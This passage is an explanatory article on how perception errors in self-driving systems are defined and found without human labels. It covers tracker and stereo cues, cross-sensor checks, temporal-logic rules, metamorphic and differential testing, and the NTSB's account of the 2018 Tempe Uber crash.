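# Automatic discovery of perception failures in learned self-driving systems

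## How a learned driving system perceives the road, and what counts as a failure

A self-driving system is software that uses data from a vehicle's sensors to determine how to steer, accelerate and brake. It depends on perception, the step that turns raw sensor data into estimates of where other road users are, where the lanes run and which space is free. Neural networks now do most of this estimation. They learn from examples, typically images in which people have drawn a box around every vehicle and pedestrian, and then apply the learned patterns to new roads. They also make mistakes, which nobody marks during an ordinary drive.

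Some researchers look for these mistakes automatically, either in recorded drives or by searching for conditions that cause them. Others introduce faults into the sensors, software or computer hardware and test whether the vehicle stays safe.

### One camera frame, from sensor to brakes

Cameras supply most of the information about what an object is. Lidar, which times laser pulses, gives accurate 3D shape and distance. Radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves and is less affected by darkness and bad weather (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*).

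Suppose the front camera records a frame with a van 40 metres ahead. In a modular system, which consists of separate programs that pass results along, a detector draws a box around the van and attaches a class ("vehicle") and a confidence score. A tracker matches that box to the van's position in earlier frames and estimates its speed. The result goes into a running record of lane markings, vehicles and other objects with their trajectories, which Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) call the world model in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. A prediction module extends the van's track a few seconds into the future, and a planner picks a path and speed that stay clear of it. A controller then converts the plan into smooth throttle, brake and steering commands. Engineers call the whole system the driving agent and the vehicle it controls the ego vehicle. Baidu's open-source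 system Apollo has this layout, plus a routing module that chooses the sequence of lanes to the destination.

The system repeats all of this many times a second, so one missed detection (a real object that the detector does not report, also called a false negative) often does no harm. If glare hides the van for one frame, the tracker still has its position from earlier frames and will very likely keep tracking it, according to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021). A long run of missed detections is more serious because the car travels much farther in that time. At 33.5 metres per second, roughly US freeway speed, it covers 1.1 metres between frames at 30 frames a second, and 67 metres in two seconds.

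### Driver assistance and end-to-end models

Some driving systems rely on a human driver who stays responsible for the car. One is openpilot, an open-source product from comma.ai that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Under the design rules on comma.ai's *Safety* page, the driver must be able to take over at once by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too fast for the driver to react. For steering, this means a one-metre sideways shift must take at least about 0.9 seconds.

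comma.ai's *Limitations* page is frank about the rest. openpilot does not detect stop lights or speed limits, may not steer around stopped vehicles or pedestrians, and on a curve may lose the car ahead and speed up. For a fully automated taxi any of these would be a serious defect. For openpilot they are documented behaviour, with the driver as the backup, so whether a given miss counts as a failure depends partly on what the system was supposed to do.

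Most self-driving systems rely on hand-coded perception outputs and engineered driving rules, according to *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025). The alternative is an end-to-end driving model, a network trained as a whole to map sensor data to a path or to controls. openpilot has moved toward this design since 2021. In *openpilot 0.11*, which comma.ai released in 2026, the software still outputs lane lines and road edges, but only to draw them on a screen. It also displays the position of the car ahead, which it uses as a fallback too. The accuracy of the displayed lane lines therefore doesn't establish whether the car will steer correctly. Because the design has changed, experiments on old versions of openpilot tested a rather different system.

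Other end-to-end models keep more of the modular structure. UniAD learns perception, prediction and planning jointly from several cameras. TransFuser merges camera images with lidar scans in a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, and outputs a short series of points for the car to drive through.

Vision-language-action (VLA) driving models start from a pretrained network that handles images and text. *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) tests three of these models. AutoVLA takes the last four frames, spaced half a second apart, from each of three forward-facing cameras, plus the car's speed and acceleration and a command such as "turn left". It outputs ten positions covering the next five seconds. Qwen-Drive takes the same frames and also plans five seconds ahead. Impromptu-VLA gets only the current front image and a text description of the car's recent motion,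 and plans three seconds ahead.

### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. Possenti and colleagues take their definitions from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. An error is a wrong value that results from a fault, such as a measurement that differs from the true value. A failure is the loss of an intended behaviour.

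In the van example, suppose the camera's bracket slips and tilts it slightly, which is a fault. The software then estimates that the van is 50 metres away when it is 40, which is an error. The car stops keeping its proper following distance, which is a failure. This failure creates a hazard, an unsafe state that can lead to a crash. One step does not always lead to the next. A lidar reading might correct the distance, or the van might turn off before the gap matters.

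Now suppose the bracket is fine, but low sun washes out the image and the network does not report the van at all. The result on the road is the same or worse, yet nothing has malfunctioned, because the camera, the computer and the network all work as built. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and analysis under it is based on the assumption that a vehicle is safe if it follows its specification perfectly. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why this assumption fails for automated driving. Road conditions vary almost endlessly, so the specification will always leave some out, and a learned algorithm has performance limits even under conditions its designers foresaw.

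A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the remaining cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). In its terms, the network has a functional insufficiency, and the low sun is a triggering condition that exposes it.

openpilot shows how far apart the two kinds of safety can lie. A small separate microcontroller, the panda, limits what the rest of the software can make the car do. According to comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, none of the product's functional safety depends on the neural network. A tinkerer could install a model that misses every parked car, and functional safety in this sense would remain intact. The parked cars would be less well protected.

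Research on fault injection tends to use the word "fault" more loosely. Possenti and colleagues apply it to anything that corrupts a sensor's output, from a damaged lens to fog, though they note that fog belongs under ISO 21448.

### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018 a Volvo SUV under the control of Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the vehicle's logs. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is an unusually detailed public record of a perception failure:

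| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
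| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But the software predicted an object's path from its class and tracking history, and it discarded that history whenever the class changed. It treated an object classified as "other" as static, and assumed by default that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Because her classification kept changing, the software repeatedly lost the crucial fact that she was moving steadily sideways. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even for pedestrians, its list of possible goals did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk, though it could sometimes infer such a path for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian.

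The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests, to avoid radar interference.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the distraction of the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip. Its incomplete specification, which left out jaywalking, and the performance limits of its classifier both appear to fall under ISO 21448.

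Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to allow for jaywalking. It then simulated the crash with a September 2018 version, which classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself and already knew the correct response to the scenario.

### Scoring a detector

A tester judges detections against ground truth, the correct answer, which comes from human labels or a simulator. The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area where they overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the labelled box around a van is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 20 pixels too far right. The overlap is 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels, and the total area covered is 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 pixels,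 so the IoU is about 0.67. The detector has found the van if the threshold is 0.5, but at 0.7, which is also common, the same output counts as a missed van plus a false alarm.

Once each detection counts as right or wrong, precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. They pull against each other, because a detector that reports only its most confident boxes makes few false alarms and misses more. Imagine a set of images with four vehicles in total, and a detector that outputs five boxes. Going down the list from the most confident:

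| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | No | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) summarizes this table as one number between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, it takes the precision at the point where the detector finds each real object, counts zero for any object it never finds, and averages these values. Here that gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Benchmarks smooth the curve differently, so their AP figures are not always comparable. AP also gives a parked car far down a side street the same weight as one braking directly ahead, so it is only a rough guide to safety.

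### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

A detector's score describes only one stage of the pipeline. An easier way to test a whole driving agent is open-loop testing, which replays a recording and compares the agent's planned path with the one the human driver took. The agent's outputs have no effect on what it sees next, so if it plans to drift half a metre to the left, the next frame still comes from where the human was. In closed-loop testing, the agent's commands move the vehicle, so small errors can build up, or the agent can recover from them.

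Open-loop scores can overstate how well a planner drives. On nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Singapore and Boston, the usual score is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. This distance depends mostly on the car's own current motion, so a planner can score well while using little information about the road. Guo and Song therefore count collisions between the planned path and the recorded positions of other road users, a check that the human drivers' own paths always pass. This is a better measure, but the recorded road users cannot react to the planned path.

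Closed-loop tests of dangerous situations mostly happen in simulation. The standard tool in academic work is CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. Because CARLA places every object itself, it provides perfect ground truth automatically, but its scenes are less realistic than real roads. Its images improved when version 0.10.0 moved from Unreal Engine 4.26 to 5.5 (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*), but earlier experiments used the older graphics. Driving models can also learn to rely on simulator quirks that don't exist on real roads. *openpilot 0.11* describes this problem in comma.ai's own training with hand-coded simulators.

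### More frames than anyone can label

Real recordings are realistic, but they don't come with labels showing what was on the road. In February 2026, Waymo (2026), which runs robotaxis in several US cities, reported a total of nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. comma.ai trained the learned simulator behind *openpilot 0.11* on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, which is 750 million frames at the simulator's rate of five frames a second. Labeling one frame a minute, a person would need over 6,000 working years to finish, and the fleet would record more video in the meantime.

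Companies have long relied on people to pick out the interesting moments in test drives. Uber's staff reviewed segments of camera video, and its operators tagged odd events as they drove. Before the crash, its test vehicles had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing mid-block. Earlier recordings may well have contained the same flickering labels on a pedestrian who crossed safely. Finding such cases at that scale would have required a test oracle (a rule or reference for judging whether an output is wrong) that didn't need a human label for every frame.

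## Finding missed objects in unlabelled recordings

If a detector reports a car in one frame, nothing in the next and the same car in the frame after that, it very probably missed the car in the middle frame, because a real car would not disappear for a tenth of a second. Software can find these gaps without human labels. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) used this idea to build a system that searches recorded drives for missed objects. To their knowledge, it was the first complete system of this kind for driving data.

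The system looks only for missed detections. The detectors of the time missed many more objects than they falsely reported, and test drivers tend to notice false alarms because the car brakes or swerves for no reason. When a detector misses a car and no trouble follows, the driver gets no such signal. The method needs only the camera recordings, so it also works on human-driven miles and old archives.

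### Two ways to predict a box

The temporal cue uses a tracker, which follows a patch of the image from frame to frame once the detector has found a car there. The tracker does not need to recognize the patch as a car, so it can often keep following the car when the detector fails.

In each frame, the system pairs the tracker's boxes with the detector's boxes. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, to find the set of pairs with the lowest total 1 − IoU. Each pair must have an IoU of at least 50%. Any unmatched tracker box becomes a hypothesis that the detector missed a car there.

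The stereo cue uses two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and this shift, the disparity, is larger for nearer objects. Software estimates the disparity at every pixel by matching small blocks between the images. The system takes the median disparity inside each detection box from the right camera, which limits the effect of bad estimates. It shifts the box by that amount into the left image, then pairs the shifted boxes with the left camera's detections by the same rule as before.

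Many hypotheses are wrong. Trackers drift, produce duplicates or draw loose boxes. Disparity estimates are poor for small objects, and a car visible to the right camera may be hidden from the left one. A false detection in one camera's image can also be wrongly counted as a missed car in the other's.

To sort them, Ramanagopal and colleagues trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, with 30 trees. It receives 11 numbers for each hypothesis:

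- the position, width, height and confidence of the box (five numbers);
- how many detections overlap it, with their median overlap and median confidence (three numbers);
- the same three numbers for other tracked or shifted boxes that overlap it.

The temporal cue adds a twelfth number, the length of the track. None of these numbers describes what the image looks like inside the box, and the coordinates don't depend on image size. Both properties probably help the forest transfer from one camera or dataset to another.

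### One parked car in four frames

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the ego vehicle records ten frames a second as it approaches a parked car, and the system ignores detections with a confidence below 0.5.

| Frame | Detector's output | Tracker's output | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car, confidence 0.91 | Starts a track | n/a | No hypothesis |
| 2 | Car, confidence 0.88 | Box one pixel to the left | 0.98 | Match |
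| 3 | Nothing above 0.5 | Box on the car | 0 | Hypothesis, accepted |
| 4 | Car, confidence 0.90 | Loose box around the car and a wall | 0.39 | Hypothesis, rejected |

In frame 2 both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 50 high and almost coincide, so they match easily.

In frame 3, a shadow falls across the car and the detector's confidence drops to 0.3. The tracker still finds the patch, so the forest receives a confident track of ordinary size with no overlapping detection. If 26 of the 30 trees classify the hypothesis as a miss, its score is 0.87.

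In frame 4 the detector finds the car again, but the tracker has mistakenly included part of a wall, and its box has grown to 160 by 80 pixels. The car's box lies inside it, so the IoU is 5,000 / 12,800, or 0.39. That is too low for a match, so the system creates a hypothesis even though the detector found the car. This time the forest's input includes a confident detection inside the box, and only four trees vote for a miss. Without the forest, the system would have counted two misses instead of one.

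### From game images to KITTI

Testing both cues requires long stereo recordings in which every car is labelled. Ramanagopal and colleagues used a game engine to generate 104 sequences containing 80,655 stereo pairs, at ten pairs a second. They used 12 sequences to train the tracker and the forests and kept the other 92 for testing. The three detectors, SSD, Faster R-CNN and RRC, were trained on a separate set of images from the same game. All the experiments covered only cars.

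The group then ran everything unchanged on KITTI, a public dataset of real drives in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. They used KITTI's labels only to grade the results. The table gives the AP for telling real misses from false hypotheses. The naive rule accepts every hypothesis.

| Detector | Cue | KITTI, naive | KITTI, forest | Game, naive | Game, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Temporal | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
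| SSD | Stereo | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | Temporal | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stereo | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| RRC | Temporal | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| RRC | Stereo | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The forest improves AP in every row, and most where the detector is weak. If every hypothesis has the same score, AP is the share of hypotheses that are real misses. The naive AP for RRC is 0.87, so nearly nine in ten unmatched tracks were probably real misses before the forest scored them. The tracker therefore accounts for most of the 0.94 AP reached with the forest.

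The system scores higher on the real streets in KITTI than on the game, even though it was trained on the game. Ramanagopal and colleagues attribute this to the game's many small, half-hidden cars. KITTI was the easier test because it leaves such cars out of its grading.

The two cues mostly find different misses. For RRC on KITTI, the temporal cue flagged 1,335 errors and the stereo cue 1,509. Only 493 of the 2,351 distinct errors, about a fifth, were flagged by both. A half-second shadow affects both cameras alike, while a car near the detector's threshold may be detected in only one of the two images. A fleet with stereo cameras would benefit from running both cues.

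The group also added the flagged boxes to the detectors' output. This raised the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 69.6% to 73.9% for SSD, from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN and from 84.0% to 87.5% for RRC.

### What the 0.94 leaves out

These F1 gains look small next to an AP of 0.94 because the AP measures how well the forest ranks hypotheses, not how many missed cars the system finds. A car that the detector never reports, in any frame or from either camera, produces no hypothesis and doesn't affect the AP. If a detector misses a car 1,000 times and 250 of these misses become hypotheses, a forest that ranks the 250 perfectly gets an AP of 1.0, even though the system has found only a quarter of the misses. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot find objects the detector never detects, but their AP doesn't show how many there are.

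The F1 scores allow a rough estimate of the share of missed cars that the system recovered. If a detector makes no false alarms, its F1 is 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. On that assumption, RRC's recall rose from about 72% to 78%, so the system recovered roughly a fifth of the cars that RRC had missed. The share would be about a ninth for SSD and only 4% for Faster R-CNN. Real detectors do make false alarms, and with a precision of 90%, RRC's share would be nearer 30%, but most of the missed cars would still be undetected.

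The temporal cue also fails in a case that the group uses to explain why misses matter. A car pulls out of a driveway, and the detector first reports it ten frames later, perhaps too late to avoid a crash. The tracker needs a detection to start from, so it has nothing to carry forward during those ten frames. The stereo cue might catch the car if the other camera's detections include it.

The detectors in the experiment were also weak by KITTI standards. With a required IoU of 70%, they had an AP of 0.45 (SSD), 0.54 (Faster R-CNN) and 0.68 (RRC) on KITTI, where detectors trained on real street images do much better. Weak detectors flicker a lot, which makes many of their errors easy to find, while strong detectors make fewer errors, and a larger share of those may be objects that they never report at all. The forest's score did rise with the quality of the detector, which is encouraging,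 but the experiment can't show whether the trend continues for current detectors.

Errors in KITTI's labels probably have the opposite effect. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel all 7,481 training images of KITTI's detection set. In a sample of 600 images, the original labels lacked 41.5% of the visible objects, but that figure is inflated because it includes regions that KITTI deliberately excludes from grading. Among clearly recognizable objects at least 40 pixels high, they found 961 missing boxes, equal to 2.4% of the original labels. Ramanagopal and colleagues used KITTI's tracking set, which has its own labels. If it has similar gaps, some of the hypotheses that counted as wrong were real missed cars, and the 0.94 is slightly too low.

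### Mapping errors to places

For a test closer to real use, the group retrained the detectors, tracker and forests on KITTI and ran them on Oxford RobotCar, a collection of repeated drives through Oxford without object labels. With the RRC detector, the system flagged 6,272 possible errors in overcast weather and 5,798 in sunshine, from about the same number of images. Without labels, nobody knows how many of these are real. All three detectors found fewer cars in Oxford than in KITTI, so the number of cars they never reported probably rose.

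The recordings include the vehicle's position, so the group could count the flagged errors per frame in each part of the map. Several intersections had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar. On KITTI, the group used lidar distances to place each missed car in its lane. A test team could send vehicles back to the intersections with high error rates, or check whether the errors cluster at a certain time of day or when the car drives toward the sun.

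The map can mislead because the number of misses per frame also rises with traffic. An intersection with twice as many cars will show about twice as many misses even if the detector does equally well there. Dividing by the number of detected cars would make the comparison fairer, though that count still leaves out cars the detector never reports.

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used GPS in a similar way for a whole driving model. They counted a failure wherever the model's steering or speed differed too much from the human driver's. This method also needs no object labels, but it doesn't distinguish a missed car from a bad decision about a car the model had registered.

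### Using later frames

Ramanagopal and colleagues carried boxes forward in time only. Carrying them for longer would not help much. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, keeps an object's box when the detector briefly loses the object. In early trials, keeping boxes for five or eight frames reduced accuracy because they remained after they no longer fit. With a recording, a better option is to use the frames after the gap as well.

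Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection*, looked for single video frames that lacked a detection present in the frames just before and after. They checked 300 of these frames by hand for pedestrians, and 83% were real misses. In some of the others, something may have briefly hidden the person.

Jin and colleagues also retrained the detector on the missed objects they found. Ramanagopal and colleagues had called this step deceptively hard, because training normally treats every unlabelled part of an image as background, so if the system finds one missed car and overlooks another in the same image, the detector learns to ignore the second. Retraining still helped. For Faster R-CNN, the miss rate for pedestrians (averaged over several false-alarm levels) fell from 23.8% to 19.4%. Training for longer without the new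 images lowered it only to 22.4%.

Companies have since made much greater use of later frames. A perception system on the road has to respond within milliseconds using a limited computer, while an offline labelling model can run a larger network in a data centre and use the whole recording. Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2021) describes how the robotaxi company compares the two outputs to find difficult scenes in its fleet data. If the offline model detects a pedestrian before and after a moment when the online system reports nobody, the offline model infers that the pedestrian was there throughout. The comparison can also find the late detection in the driveway, since the offline model can track the car backward from the moment it becomes obvious.

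Motional does not report how many misses this uncovers. In its example, the pedestrian is hidden behind a tree, so no detector could find them in the image. A log search that counts every such case as a perception failure will produce a long list of errors that a better detector could not fix. The case is still useful for testing the planner, which should keep track of the pedestrian while they are hidden.

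The method also depends on the offline labels being right. On Waymo's public dataset, the offline labeller in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* performed about as well as human labels. *MotionSync* (Ahuja, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2026) shows how later frames can improve tracking. Its tracker first runs forward, as it would on the road. After the recording ends, a second pass smooths each track using later positions and fills gaps using the positions before and after them. It discards any filled-in path that would require an implausible acceleration, and leaves very long gaps empty.

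For cars on KITTI, the full system had 578 misses, compared with 1,252 for the published tracker it extends. On Waymo's data, the share of missed objects fell only from 18.0% to 17.4%. Ahuja and colleagues write that refinement "cannot manufacture detections it was not given", and the difference between the two datasets suggests that most of the misses in Waymo's data were not gaps in an otherwise good track.

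Their labelling experiment shows more clearly that using later frames helps. They trained one detector with human labels for 10% of the Waymo sequences and machine labels for the rest. Its mean AP over all classes was 62.4% when the machine labels came from the second pass and 59.1% when they came from the forward tracker alone. It was 53.6% with no machine labels and 67.4% with human labels for all the sequences.

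Filling in a position between two sightings is also more accurate than projecting it from one side. In *BeyondSight* (2026), which generates labels for hidden objects in nuScenes, the average position error was 0.24 metres for positions filled in from both sides and 0.56 metres for projected ones. The two groups contain different objects, so the comparison is not exact. Errors grew with time, from 0.14 metres in the first two seconds to 1.11 metres after four to six seconds.

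### Checking a camera against lidar

Another sensor can reveal a car that the camera-based detector misses. How often this works depends on how much the sensors' blind spots overlap. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* by running a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and checking each of 187,544 labelled objects against both. Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%.

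The camera detector therefore missed 53.6% of the objects, and the lidar detector found about 42% of those. The same calculation by distance gives a less even picture:

| Distance | Missed by the camera detector | Share of these found by the lidar detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 72% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 54% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 43% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 24% | 58.3% |

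Lidar is a good check on a camera close to the car but a poor one at the distances where a fast car needs to start braking. Cameras are a weaker check on lidar. The camera detector found only about 22% of the objects the lidar detector missed, including 30% of the missed traffic cones and 10% of the missed trucks.

Some of these misses are errors of position. A detection counted only if its IoU with the labelled box, viewed from above, was at least 0.3, and for a pedestrian, half a metre of error in distance is enough to fall below that. Cao and colleagues could also use labels to check which detector was right. In an unlabelled log, a lidar detection without a matching camera detection could just as well be a false alarm, so the search would again need something like the random forest to sort the candidates.

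Raw lidar points can help find objects that no network recognizes. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system for running driving agents, groups non-ground points into clusters and flags any cluster that does not match a current detection. Because harmless objects such as bushes also produce clusters, *AutoAgent0* treats the flagged clusters as candidates for inspection and can pass those that keep recurring to a vision-language model for review. It does this while driving, but a similar search could be run on recorded logs.

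### Misses without a disagreement

If an object is missed in every frame and by every sensor, there are no detections to compare. The detector's internal state is one remaining source of evidence.

*Uncertainty Guided Data Curation* (2026) gives lidar detectors an uncertainty estimate for every patch of ground around the car, including patches where the detector reports nothing. People then inspect the most uncertain regions for missed objects. The detector missed at least one object in nearly 24% of scenes. The uncertainty estimate caught only 15% of these cases for one detector and 11% for another.

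Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a small network to predict misses from a lidar detector's internal activations over the last few frames. A frame counted as a miss if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car, which happened in 15% of test frames. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the best version identified the one with the miss about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

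*TRIM* is designed to warn the car while it drives, so it cannot use later frames. It would be of little use for filtering logs. At a setting that catches 95% of the frames with a missed object, it would also flag 76% of the frames without one. A reviewer would have to look at about 79% of the recording, and *TRIM* does not indicate where in the frame the missed object is.

Developers can also look for the consequences of a miss. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes "Critic" models that search driving logs for problematic scenarios. Because these models assess how the car drove, they could in principle detect a miss that caused no disagreement between sensors, if it changed the car's behaviour. Logical rules and comparisons between different networks can catch some of the misses that didn't affect its behaviour. But if every detector missed a pedestrian who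 stayed on the pavement as the car passed, the miss would probably go unnoticed.

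## Other ways to flag errors without labels, and how to sort them into types

A tracker, a second camera or an offline labelling model can expose a missed car by estimating where it should be. Developers can also check an output against a written rule, or compare it with the output from a slightly altered image, another software version or another sensor. They can also have a general-purpose AI model check it. Each method catches only some errors, so none fully replaces ground truth. On a fleet's recordings, any of these methods would flag far more cases than people could review one at a time, so developers also need a way to group the cases by type.

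### Rules that every output must satisfy

Some outputs are wrong whatever the camera recorded, such as a car that vanishes for a single frame. Developers can write rules that exclude such outputs, which Kang and colleagues call model assertions, and software can check every frame of a recording against them. One rule covers the vanishing car:

*If the detector reports an object in frame t − 1 and again in frame t + 1, it must also report it in frame t.*

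Under this rule, a detector that reports an object in the frames immediately before and after a given frame should also report it in that frame.

Checking this rule requires only the detector's list of boxes, not the images, so searching an archive takes little compute. It is harder to decide whether the boxes in frames t − 1 and t + 1 belong to the same object. Software can match boxes that overlap, but a cyclist who crosses close to the car may move too far between those frames for the boxes to overlap. The rule also ignores gaps of two frames or more. A developer can extend it to longer gaps, but it will then flag more objects that had only passed behind something.

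Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "in the next five frames" to ordinary logic, so that rules spanning many frames can be written precisely. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) is a version for perception, whose rules can also refer to an object's class and the detector's confidence. A later tool, PerceMon, monitors perception while the system runs. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives an example of a TQTL rule in which any object that is a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 must remain a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 in each of the next five frames.

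Suppose the probabilities assigned to a cyclist over six frames are 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.55, 0.71 and 0.80. The first exceeds 0.7, so the rule requires the next five to exceed 0.6, and the fourth frame violates it. The second and third frames also exceed 0.7, so this one dip causes three violations, which the software should merge into a single case. The gap between the two thresholds prevents an alarm each time the probability fluctuates around 0.7.

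A similar rule for all classes might have flagged the Tempe pedestrian 5.2 seconds before impact, when her label changed from "vehicle" to "other", if the classifier was confident enough in the first label. But such a rule can't detect an error that stays the same over time, so it would not have flagged her if the software had classified her as a vehicle throughout.

### Altering the input

Metamorphic testing runs a system on an original input and on a modified copy, then checks whether the two outputs have the expected relationship, called a metamorphic relation. In the simplest kind, a harmless change must not affect the result. For example, slightly darkening a street image should leave every bounding box where it was. Other changes should alter the output in a predictable way, so mirroring the image should mirror the boxes.

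If the detector finds a car in the original but not in the darkened copy, it has either missed a car in the copy or reported a non-existent one in the original. Either way, the tester knows that one output is wrong without knowing what was on the road.

Other relations require the output to change in a certain direction. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that should slow down when visibility drops. Many speeds are acceptable in fog, so the relation only requires a lower speed than before, and nobody has to specify the right one.

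If the detector misses a van in both the original image and the darkened copy, the relation still holds, so the test does not flag the error. The relation can also be wrong when the copy is so dark that a person could not find the van either. A missing box is then not an error, so the tester has to set a limit on how much darkening counts as harmless.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues use metamorphic relations to compare two versions of a driving system. For each scenario and each change to it, they measure how badly each version violates the relation and take the difference. Suppose the relation requires a car to drive at least 20% slower in fog. One version slows from 50 to 40 km/h, which is just enough. The other slows only to 47 km/h, which is 7 km/h too fast, so the difference is 7 km/h. If both had slowed to 47 km/h, the difference would be zero, even though both had failed. The measure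 suits a developer who wants to know what an update has changed, but it is little help in finding flaws that both versions share.

The group tested the method on InterFuser, an end-to-end driving model, in the CARLA simulator. The method found up to 287% more distinct severe differences between versions than simpler search methods did. That figure measures how well the search chose its scenarios, not what share of InterFuser's failures it found.

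### Comparing software versions

Differential testing runs similar programs on the same input and uses each as a check on the others, so it needs no relation between inputs. Its main attraction for ordinary software, according to Petsios, Tang and colleagues in *NEZHA*, is that it can find bugs that don't cause a crash. Researchers also adopted it early for neural networks. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes work that generated new test inputs for differential testing from a network's gradients, which show how small changes to an image affect the output.

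Driving makes the comparison harder because two systems can disagree and both be right. One might pass a parked van with a metre to spare and the other with a metre and a half. *A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures Leveraging Arbitrary Inputs* (Woodlief, Hildebrandt and Elbaum, 2025) presents DiffTest4AV, a tool that uses statistics to separate meaningful differences from normal variation, rates how severe they are, and checks whether they persist over a sequence of images. Persistence matters because a wrong steering command that lasts one frame barely moves the car off course, while one that lasts a full second may take it out of its lane.

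Woodlief and colleagues ran five versions of openpilot on images from three public datasets, none of which were labeled with the correct steering. DiffTest4AV found failures that were severe, statistically clear and long-lasting. Any suitable collection of road images can be used this way, including images from places where openpilot's developers have never driven. However, the test is open-loop because the images are recorded. A lasting disagreement between versions means that at least one probably steered badly, but it doesn't show that the car would have crashed.

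Disagreement also doesn't show which version is wrong, so someone still has to look at the images. A majority vote would give the wrong answer in the case that developers care about most. If four old versions all ignore an obstacle and the newest one steers around it, the vote would mark the improvement as the failure.

If all five versions miss the obstacle, nothing is flagged. This is a risk with successive versions of one product, since they may share training data and parts of their design.

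### Comparing sensors and modules

Antonante and colleagues compared the parts of a single system. They used version 7 of Baidu's Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. Apollo has separate camera, lidar and radar detectors, and a fusion module that merges their results. This gives four lists of obstacles and six ways to pair them. For each pair, the group wrote three tests:

- The misdetection test fails if the two lists contain different numbers of obstacles.
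- The misposition test matches each obstacle with its nearest counterpart in the other list and fails if any matched pair is at least 2.5 metres apart.
- The misclassification test fails if the two obstacles in any matched pair have different classes.

The 18 tests consider only obstacles that both sensors should be able to detect and that are within five metres of a drivable lane.

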